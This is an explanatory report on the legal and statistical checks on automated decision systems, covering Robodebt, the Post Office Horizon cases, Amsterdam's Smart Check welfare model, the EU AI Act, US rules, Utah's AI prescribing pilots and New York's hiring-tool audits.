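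Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the government promised to deal with the problem through court rules. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, was wary. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of making prosecutors prove in every case that a computer worked. The concern is fair, because nearly every trial now includes phone records, bank statements or camera footage, but Chakrabarti's March version would have exempted unchallenged evidence. The committee approved a much narrower draft, meant to encourage compliance with existing conditions for hearsay and other evidence from the same computer, and sent it to ministers to discuss with the peers. The next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, took effect in October without that draft, and the presumption stayed in place.

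Baroness Kidron, another peer, asked the government how somebody could prove a glitch "without having proper access to the system" that produced the evidence, according to Parallel Parliament. A disclosure rule would address her question more directly than changing the presumption.

In American federal courts, a proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability tests for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules chose to revise the proposal and study it further, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

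### One case at a time, or everyone at once

An individual appeal works well when the error affects one person. If a clerk or a program has misread a woman's payslip, she is best placed to notice, and correcting her file solves the problem. But if the rule itself is wrong, it can stay in use even after someone wins an appeal, as happened with Robodebt's tribunal cases. If the 2,000 people refused under the hyphen rule appealed as rarely as American insurance customers do, six would appeal. Even if all six won, the other 1,994 would still have no money.

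Appeals could be more effective if tribunals published their decisions and if any agency that lost an appeal had to search for everyone else in the same position. Software makes this search easy if the agency has kept its records.

A class action means that each person doesn't have to sue separately, and it can force the disclosure of a secret formula, as it did in Idaho. But it is slow and expensive, and lawyers first have to find a case and the money to fight it. In 2019, 555 subpostmasters won a £57.75 million settlement and a ruling that Horizon had been unreliable. Legal and funding costs took most of the settlement, leaving about £20,000 each. The government later agreed to pay more. Judges may also refuse to treat people as a group if the software affected them in different ways, which is what Workday is now arguing.

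Complaining to an ombudsman is free, and an ombudsman can investigate a whole system based on a few complaints. But ombudsmen usually cannot order anyone to act, and they depend on officials to be honest with them, as Australia's ombudsman found with Robodebt.

Automatic correction helps people who never complained, including those who are dead, ill or unaware that anything went wrong. By January 2024, four years after the ruling on Horizon, courts had overturned only about a tenth of the convictions. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed hundreds more when it became law on 24 May 2024 (Mayer Brown, 2025). The Act probably cleared some guilty people too. Ministers accepted this, and asked those who claimed compensation to sign a statement that they had not committed the crime. Some lawyers also objected to Parliament overruling the courts. These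 objections are much weaker for a benefit or an exam grade, because an agency that corrects its own decisions overrules nobody, and a few undeserved payments do little harm compared with thousands of wrongful refusals.

The Act did not cover Capture, the faulty accounting program that some branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon. Fewer than 30 people have Capture convictions, according to the Labour peer Lord Beamish in the March debate, and each has to go through the commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice. The Post Office at first told him it had no information about the program. It has since opposed the first case to reach the Court of Appeal, although Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reported in June that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were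 unsafe. One convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is pursuing the appeal for her.

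## What can be checked before a system is allowed to decide?

Appeals and lawsuits begin after the damage is done, and most people never bring one. To find faults before its software decides anything, an organisation can check that the law allows the decision, test the software on past cases, run it alongside human staff without using its results, assess in writing whom it could harm, and describe it in a public register. Amsterdam did nearly all of this with Smart Check, a machine-learning model for its welfare office, but dropped the model in 2023.

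### Is the decision lawful?

A reviewer can check a system's legal basis by comparing each step of the program with the statute. This would have stopped Robodebt, because it averaged a year's income when the law was based on fortnightly income.

It is easy, though, to check only whether the law allows a computer to be used, and not whether it allows the method the computer applies. The Australian Information Commissioner's office oversees public access to government information. Its *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* identifies 64 federal statutes that let officials automate decisions. Since 2001, one of them has let the head of the welfare department use computer programs for any decision an officer could make under social security law. That provision was in force throughout Robodebt and permitted the use of a computer, but it did not permit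 the scheme's income averaging.

A legal check also misses rules that are lawful but harsh, such as the Dutch all-or-nothing interpretation of childcare benefit law, which the courts upheld until 2019. The check is less useful for a learned model, which may contain no written rule to check. Public bodies generally need legal authority for any decision, automated or not, and European data protection law requires a legal basis for using personal data.

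### Testing on past cases

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checked each welfare application for irregularities and could refer it to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, saving €2.4 million a year.

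The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, and sent anyone who scored above 0.56 to the investigators. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They also chose a type of model that shows how much each fact contributes to the score.

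Developers can test a model on past cases by holding back some old records, running the model on them and comparing its answers with the known outcomes. This costs little, harms nobody and exposes gross errors. But as with Ofqual's tests on 2019 grades, the result is only as good as the match between the test data and real use. In Amsterdam the match was poor because the old investigations covered only people who were already under suspicion. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of all applicants. The city admitted that the label was partly subjective, so if caseworkers had been too suspicious of one group, a model that reproduced their judgements would have scored well.

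US federal agencies must run such tests before using "high-impact" AI, under a 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office. If a vendor won't reveal how its product works, the agency can test it by submitting cases and studying the answers. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to test them too.

### A trial without consequences

In a silent trial, the software scores current cases while staff decide them without seeing the scores, and somebody later compares the scores with the decisions. Amsterdam came close to this when it ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do.

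Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
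| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. Such conflicts are normal when groups differ in how often they make serious errors. Suppose 20 of 100 people in one group have made a serious error, and 40 of 100 in another. A model catches three-quarters of the people with serious errors in each group and wrongly flags a quarter of everyone else. It flags 35 people in the first group, 20 of them wrongly, and 45 in the second, 15 of them wrongly. People without serious errors are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, but 57 per cent of the flags are wrong in the first group and 33 per cent in the second.

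Amsterdam chose the second measure in the table because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was reasonable for people who might be investigated, but it was a political choice that no test could settle.

The developers then tried to correct the bias by changing the weight of each old case in training. They gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. On the trial data, this nearly equalised the shares of the two groups that were wrongly flagged, but it widened the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong. It also made the model worse for full-time parents, whom it was already more likely to flag wrongly. The city's bias analysis had not looked at parenthood, and a trial can reveal bias only against groups that are compared.

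A silent trial also can't show how staff will behave once they see the scores, so it does not measure automation bias. None of the laws discussed below specifically requires a silent trial.

### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias came back in the opposite direction.

| Stage | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers before Smart Check | Dutch people more likely to be wrongly flagged | Women more likely |
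| First model | Non-Dutch people 30% more likely; non-Western nationals almost twice as likely as Western ones | Men 14% more likely |
| Corrected model on trial data | Almost equal | Men still more likely |
| Corrected model in the pilot | Dutch people more likely | Women 22% more likely |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications that deserved flagging. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low, as one would expect of a model trained mostly on suspicious cases. The city could have raised the cut-off, but the new bias was harder to explain.

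Some of that bias may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and half were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, roughly 15 per cent of pilots this size would show a gap of at least 18 people. The real numbers may differ, but with so few wrong flags, the city could not have been very certain whether the model was biased.

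Accounts also conflict on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article says they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced their screening, so the city could no longer compare its results with theirs. If Lighthouse Reports is right, Amsterdam gave up its most useful safeguard when the model began to affect real applicants.

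Paul de Koning, who managed Amsterdam's pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended it in November 2023. He had good reason, since nobody could show that the model was fairer or more accurate than the staff. But the work went back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on that bias, and by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

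### Impact assessments and the right to say no

Writing an impact assessment can reveal a missing appeal route or a group nobody had considered, but not how a model will perform. Nobody could have predicted the 22 per cent gap in Amsterdam's pilot from any document.

Amsterdam assessed Smart Check's effects on privacy and human rights, among other things. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, 15 people who represent welfare recipients, did not. Its objections persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The Participation Council had no power to refuse the model, although it represented the people most likely to suffer from a mistake. The city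 went ahead, and told its elected council only in the month it had set for the launch.

European data protection law has required an assessment for risky uses of personal data since 2018, whether the software is a fixed formula or a learned model. Canada turns its assessment into a score. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers software that federal departments use to make or support administrative decisions, including software that only follows written rules. Staff fill in a questionnaire on matters such as whether a wrong decision can be reversed. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, puts the system on one of four levels:

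- Level I (up to 25 per cent): little or no impact, easily reversed.
- Level II (26 to 50 per cent): moderate impact, probably reversible.
- Level III (51 to 75 per cent): high impact, difficult to reverse.
- Level IV (above 75 per cent): very high impact, irreversible.

Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points on questions about its safeguards may reduce the system's risk score by 15 per cent. This lowers a score of 55 per cent to about 47 per cent, which moves the system from level III to level II, so a person no longer has to make the final decision. The reduction is sensible if the safeguards work, but the department answers the questions about them itself.

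Departments must publish their assessments. The Treasury Board, the ministerial committee that manages the civil service, oversees the directive, and no outside regulator can impose fines. The directive does not bind provinces or private companies, and its original text exempted national security systems. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden of Western University listed about 300 uses of AI and automation in the federal government, when departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of those 300 made no decisions about people and needed no assessment, so fewer assessments were missing than these figures suggest.

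### Public registers

Journalists, courts and the public can learn from a register that a system exists, but not whether its entry is true. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check records that the model is out of use, but still states that it can pick out applications "better than a staff member" and that it treats most groups more equally than the existing process. The pilot contradicted both claims. Somebody edited the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after the city dropped the model, without removing either claim.

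Britain's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, began in 2021, and the government made it compulsory for central departments in early 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 entries in January 2025. The requirement is a government policy, with no fine for departments that ignore it. Councils and police forces can choose whether to take part.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner searched the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed on their freedom-of-information pages that they did so. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None of the 23 had published a policy on automation.

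The 17 per cent is not a compliance rate, because an agency may have the authority to automate decisions and never use it, and the OAIC did not ask the agencies whether they did. Of the six agencies known to automate decisions, four disclosed it, and the OAIC found outside evidence of automation at the other two. The public cannot tell whether the remaining 17 automate decisions, which was the problem the OAIC wanted to show.

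From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require agencies and many companies to include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies, as the Attorney-General's Department told the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner.

### Europe's postponed duties

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it does a listed job, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or assessing claims for public benefits, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. A model like Smart Check would probably count. Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, examine the training data and document how the system works. For most of the listed jobs, they certify their own compliance. The Act also has rules on human oversight and incident reports.

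*Article 27* of the EU's AI Act, published online by the European Commission, also requires an assessment of a system's effect on fundamental rights before its first use. Public bodies and private providers of public services must carry one out for most of the high-risk systems the Act lists. According to the law firm Freshfields, so must companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to reject job applicants does not have to, unless it provides public services.

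The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed jobs and to 2 August 2028 for products, on the grounds that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. It also confirms an exemption for older systems. A developer that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption rewards private companies for launching early and leaving the design alone, even when a redesign would make the system fairer.

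National regulators will do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office supervises many systems built on a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, when the same corporate group makes both the model and the system.

The same regulation also now allows developers and deployers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to test for bias. Without such data, a company can sincerely report that it found no discrimination when it had no way to check for it.

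### American agencies and Colorado

The OMB memorandum covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights, safety or access to services, whether or not a person also reviews it. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. A colleague who did not help build the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The signature is valuable because it identifies in advance someone who must answer for a failure.

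The memorandum has wide exemptions. It doesn't apply to software that only follows rules written by people, so it wouldn't cover a formula like Robodebt's. It exempts intelligence agencies and small, short pilots, which would probably have included Amsterdam's. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing. No outside body enforces the memorandum. Agencies report to OMB and must themselves stop using a system that doesn't comply.

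Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the risk management requirements for high-impact AI systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all the required fields for its 90 high-impact systems in use, and withdrew four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its only high-impact system had proper safeguards, though its inventory showed nobody had finished the independent review. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which freed them from the rules. That may well be correct for an office assistant, but reclassifying a system is also the easiest way to avoid the work. Homeland Security, whose agents use a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify, had posted no update when the article appeared.

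Colorado has moved from requiring checks before use to requiring explanations afterwards. The law it repealed in May 2026 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess high-risk systems every year. The new law drops both duties (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). A federal court had temporarily blocked the old law in April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

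The Colorado General Assembly's new text requires developers to tell customers about a system's intended uses and known limits, and deployers to notify people that they use it. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and has no right to have the score itself corrected. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to US$20,000 per violation.

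### Australia's unfinished framework

The government accepted the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations for a law on automated decisions and a body to monitor them, but has carried out neither, according to Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*.

Kate Chaney MP introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), federal agencies would have to disclose where they automate decisions and offer a fast review. Staff would have to oversee high-risk decisions and be able to override them. That would have changed the aged-care assessments, where assessors could not overrule the algorithm. Chaney cites a survey in which more than 80 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, but it is weak evidence of national opinion because it covered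 only people in her constituency who chose to respond or take part in her consultation. Because she is an independent, the bill needs government votes to pass the lower house.

iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has asked the Attorney-General to develop its own framework. Meanwhile, the government has proposed more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. A 2026 bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", meaning decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher criticised the bill in a 2026 article for UTS, their university in Sydney. They accept that software can handle routine claims with clear criteria, but they object to letting it decide how much support a person needs, a question with no single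 right answer.

The bill would also remove the usual internal review for automated decisions. If an official misjudged someone's needs, the person affected could ask a more senior official to look again, but if a computer did, the head of the agency would decide whether to step in. According to Santow and Sacher, other departments use such powers only in exceptional cases.

### Do these checks cost too much?

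According to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, companies complained that Colorado's first law would be so expensive that it would drive technology firms away from the state. Even its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, later called it "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Australia's Department of Education warned the OAIC about the administrative burden of publishing more. A small charity or council may need much the same paperwork for one simple tool as a large bank needs for a system that scores millions of people. Canada's levels address this well because they set fewer requirements for low-risk systems.

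Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. That covers building the model as well as checking it, and is less than a quarter of what the city expected to save in one year. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, pointed out that the money could have paid for staff to talk to residents. But if the city had skipped the trials, it would have put all its applicants through a model that led to more investigations and found little more.

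The complaint about paperwork is stronger. Amsterdam's written assessments and register entry supported a model that failed. Measurements on real applications revealed the failure. A regulator with limited time would learn more from the results of a trial than from another completed form. Forms are still useful for deciding what to measure, as the city's failure to consider parents showed.

Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asks why anyone should hold software to a higher standard than people when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. One reason is that a faulty model repeats its error in every case. But his point is fair where the alternative is an untested human process. Trials should normally compare the software with the people who already make the decisions, as Amsterdam did with its caseworkers.

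Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, thought no amount of testing could justify the project. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A city could run the same tests on that model, and anyone it flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter rather than be investigated.

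## What can catch failures once a system is running?

Amsterdam did not discover that its welfare model had failed until it piloted the model on real applications. A system that passes a pilot can still fail later, because the applicants change, the developer updates the software, or staff get used to agreeing with the system. Most of the people it wrongs will not appeal, so the organisation has to look for errors itself.

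### Reviewers with the time and power to disagree

An agency that wants more than nominal review can state in its rules that reviewers may replace any output without asking a supervisor and that overrides do not count against them. It can also ask reviewers for a short written reason for each override. It has to give them enough time as well. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one person can do 42 in a seven-hour day, so a daily target of 60 means some files will get less time than they need.

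Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which will apply to the listed high-risk uses from December 2027, makes some of this compulsory. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt the police and border agencies. Article 14 sets no minimum time for reviewing each case and does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

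Even reviewers with full authority may not know how to use their time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to check 82 student answers that a language model had marked. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer. Most began by regrading every answer, which they found frustrating and could not finish. Afterwards they suggested concentrating on answers with zero or full marks, or on students who might have failed because of a marking error. One participant who had looked for wrongly failed students was happier with the work than the others in the group.

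The participants also sketched alternative screens. Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark, because it encourages people to regrade every answer, and one group separated finding errors from fixing them. The participants were a dozen students and researchers, and Faas and colleagues did not test whether their ideas would catch more errors. Faas and colleagues' concern with motivation is still reasonable, because a bored reviewer may never use the authority they have. They cite an argument that an effective overseer needs "fitting intentions" as well as power and knowledge.

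### Deciding a random sample again

An agency can estimate how many errors go unnoticed by reviewing a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody has complained about. Experienced staff decide each case again from the original file, without seeing the software's output or the first decision. If the two decisions differ, a third person settles which is right. The agency corrects any wrong decision and, if a rule caused the error, looks for everyone else the rule affected.

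This would very probably have helped Ms Smith-Jones. The hyphen rule wrongly refused 2 per cent of claimants, so a random sample of 300 would have a 99.8 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Someone deciding the case from the file would have had no reason to refuse her.

A system can make many errors even when a sample of its decisions contains none. If 1 per cent of its decisions are wrong, the chance that 300 sampled decisions are all right is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 per cent. A sample of 300 with no errors therefore rules out an error rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, but it cannot rule out a rate slightly below that. In a system that makes a million decisions, such a rate could mean nearly 10,000 wrong ones.

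| Cases checked, with no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible | Wrong decisions in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A quick way to get these figures is to divide three by the number of cases checked. The result depends on that number, not on the share of decisions checked, so a sample of 300 gives about the same figure whether the system made 10,000 decisions or a million. The calculation also assumes that the second team spots every error in the sample. If it spots only 60 per cent of errors, finding none in 300 cases is consistent with an error rate of nearly 1.7 per cent.

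American states have re-examined random samples of food stamp cases for decades, and the federal government publishes the results. In the 2024 financial year it put the error rate at 10.9 per cent of the money paid, counting overpayments and underpayments together. The reviewers can see the original decision, so the check is not blind. Many European screening programmes come closer to a blind check by having two radiologists read each mammogram independently. For welfare and hiring software, having someone decide cases again without seeing the first decision is still mostly a proposal.

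### Planted errors and alarm levels

A random sample measures how well the whole process works, and planted cases can test the reviewers specifically. A manager takes old cases with known answers, attaches wrong outputs to some, and mixes them all into the normal queue. The manager records whether each reviewer catches the errors, tells the reviewer afterwards, and makes sure no planted decision reaches a real person.

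Airports already test baggage screeners by using software to insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Screeners learn of the test straight after responding. The tests may also help people stay alert. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for an object missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the images contained it, but 30 per cent of the time when only one in a hundred did. For the same reason, a manager who plants too many errors will overestimate how many real ones a reviewer catches. Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent, which is enough to raise a concern but not to discipline anyone.

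Agencies can also track how often reviewers override the software and how often appeals succeed. Neither figure means much alone. Reviewers who override 0.5 per cent of outputs may have excellent software or may not be reading the files. If blind re-decision finds that 6 per cent of final decisions are wrong, it is much more likely that they are not reading the files. Breaking the figures down by office, reason and type of claimant can show where a fault is concentrated. A sudden rise or fall after a software update also deserves attention.

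An agency can commit in advance to act when such figures reach a set threshold. Suppose that blind re-decision normally finds errors in 2 per cent of cases, and the agency promises to suspend the system whenever a monthly sample of 100 cases contains five or more errors. If the error rate stayed at 2 per cent, the rule would still suspend the system by chance about once every 20 months. If the rate rose to 8 per cent, the rule would have a 91 per cent chance of suspending the system in the first month. The agency also needs enough staff to decide cases by hand during a suspension, or it will be tempted to ignore the rule.

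Robodebt is a good argument for deciding in advance how many failures should suspend a system. The department kept using income averaging even as it lost about 29 cases at the tribunal. A rule to suspend it after ten losses would have taken the decision away from officials who were counting on the savings. Drug trials routinely have stopping rules, but there is little evidence on how well such rules work for software that decides benefits or job applications.

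### Utah's staged prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah let an app from Nolla Health begin prescribing acne creams to adults. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. The software, which presumably uses machine learning to read the images, can choose only from approved treatments. Fixed rules stop it from treating minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

Oversight loosens in three stages, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

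| Patients | What doctors check | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, by two doctors | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Up to 500 | Every case, by one doctor | Afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | At least 10 per cent, plus every reported side effect | Monthly |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes review by one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and review of a weekly sample in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

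The first 100 prescriptions will probably reveal a common fault but can easily miss a rare one. If the software makes a particular mistake once in 50 cases, there is an 87 per cent chance that it will appear in the first 100. If the mistake occurs once in 1,000 cases, there is a 90 per cent chance that it won't. Even if 500 patients had no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be 0.6 per cent, or 600 people in 100,000.

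The 95 per cent requirement is also an imprecise test when applied to only 100 cases. Software whose prescriptions doctors would reject 8 per cent of the time in the long run would still pass about 18 per cent of the time. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations, but software with a true agreement rate of exactly 96 per cent would fail about one time in five. An overall rate can also hide failures in a small group of patients. If three of the 100 patients have a skin tone that the software reads badly, it could get all three wrong and still pass.

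Suppose that 1,000 patients a month receive prescriptions, five of which are dangerous, and doctors review a random 10 per cent of the prescriptions each month. They would have a 59 per cent chance of missing all five in a given month. Over six months, they would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, but by then 30 patients would have received a dangerous prescription. A patient who reported a side effect would reveal the problem sooner. Reviewing the records, even all of them, would not reveal that a patient had left her pregnancy off the questionnaire.

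Utah has already fixed a sampling weakness in an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions first written by a doctor. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors would approve renewals for the first 250 patients, check the next 1,000 afterwards, and then sample 5 to 10 per cent a month. But the AI could renew nearly 200 medicines, so doctors might have seen some of them once or not at all. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can move to the next stage, and it has removed two drugs from the list. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a third company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, must reach more than 98 per cent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000. This test is stricter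 than Nolla's, perhaps because doctors can reasonably disagree more about which acne cream to choose than about a routine renewal.

Doctors may agree with the software even when it is wrong, especially if they see its suggestion before making their own judgement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* partly addresses this by expecting companies to publish how often doctors disagree with the AI alongside how often they disagree with one another. If two doctors choose different creams for 10 per cent of patients but disagree with the AI for only 5 per cent, they may be deferring to it. Nolla's two reviewers could provide this comparison if each chose a treatment before seeing the app's choice.

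In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement for the Doctronic pilot only after it was made, and strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass complex cases to a doctor, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. The pilot continued, and the board now has a working group that meets the state's AI office to discuss new proposals.

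The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) criticised staged designs for making human review "episodic rather than continuous". The description is fair, but continuous review achieves little if nobody reads the files. Doctors would learn more from carefully reconsidering 100 prescriptions than from approving 10,000 in a second each.

The Doctronic pilot has produced limited results so far. About three months in, doctors were still approving every renewal, and the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found potential vulnerabilities. The state did not yet have good evidence of benefits.

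Every prescription in these pilots carries the name of a licensed doctor, who counts as the prescriber even if she has never seen the case. This gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible. It also risks making the doctor a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when software that somebody else designed fails.

### Incident reports and orders to stop

Sampling is poor at finding rare disasters, so regulators also require companies to report them. Companies in Utah's pilots must report a critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. Doctors must then resume checking every prescription in advance until the state is satisfied. The state can also end a pilot at any time for any reason. But it can waive only its own rules, not federal ones. Law professor Sara Gerke asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needed federal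 approval.

Article 73 of the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. A developer must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

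Incident reporting under Article 73 of the EU AI Act works better when a medical device injures a patient than when a program wrongly refuses someone benefits. The refusal might count as a breach of fundamental rights, but the developer has to hear about it before reporting it, and the claimant may not know that anything went wrong. A rule-based scheme like Robodebt falls outside the Act, so it would produce no reports.

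Incident reports can leave out important facts, as a self-driving car crash in San Francisco showed. In October 2023, another car knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash, but its first reports left out the dragging. Three weeks after the crash, California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later paid a US$1.5 million federal penalty over the incomplete reports.

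The regulator could stop the cars quickly because it had issued the permits and there was a video to check the company's account against. Welfare agencies seldom need a permit to use software, and an ombudsman can usually only recommend that they stop using it. In the EU, national authorities will be able to make companies correct, restrict or withdraw a dangerous high-risk system, but they have not yet used those powers on the listed uses.

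### Do audits make employers comply?

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the best-known test of compulsory outside audits. Each year, an independent auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that a covered hiring tool selects, or scores above the median, and divides each share by the highest one. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish the results, but the law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool. The audit also doesn't test whether the tool picks good employees.

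*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 students looked up 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from only 13. Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because employers judge for themselves whether their tool is covered.

The state comptroller's auditors ran into the same problem when they examined the city's enforcement. According to the comptroller's press release, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), the city department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. This makes an employer that publishes a flawed audit easier to catch than one that publishes nothing. The department mostly waited for complaints, but applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they don't know to complain.

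The comptroller's auditors found problems that the city had missed. They made 13 recommendations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department committed to most of them. It is too early to say whether the department has kept that promise. City & State reported that in August 2026, in a separate follow-up on the city government's own use of AI, the comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023.

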